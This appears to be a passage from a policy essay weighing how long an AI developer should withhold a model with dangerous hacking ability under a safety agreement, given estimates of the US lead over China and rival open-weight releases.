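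Waiting 30 days is a much smaller concession than a general pause. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China, while *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* assumes three to six months. On these estimates, a 30-day wait would use up between a twelfth and a third of the lead. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. If the lead is only three months, the wait would be a serious sacrifice, especially if the agreement required several in a row.

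If an outsider publishes the weights of a model that seems as good at hacking as the one Alder is withholding, testers can download it at once and run the same tests on it, after giving it any further training an attacker could afford. If they find that it matches Alder's model on popular benchmarks but not at breaking into networks, Alder should keep waiting.

If the published model really is as dangerous as Alder's, withholding Alder's can no longer prevent that danger. Skilled attackers would probably prefer a model they can run privately to a hosted service that monitors them. Less skilled attackers might still prefer a hosted version of Alder's model because it needs no expensive hardware, so its safeguards would matter. If those safeguards are good, the agreement could reasonably let Alder offer the hosted version, which would also help defenders.

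Publishing Alder's weights would be harder to justify, because if Alder's model were better in any dangerous respect, anyone could build on that advantage permanently. Evaluators should also limit any exception to the ability that the rival has already released. For example, a rival's release of a hacking model wouldn't justify releasing a model that helps people make pathogens.

The parties should not automatically raise their threshold to match each new outside release, because the least careful developer capable of building such models would then set the threshold for everyone. They could instead grant exceptions one model at a time and keep withholding models more dangerous than those already public. If the nearest outsider were six months behind, withholding those models would still give defenders up to six months to prepare for each new ability.
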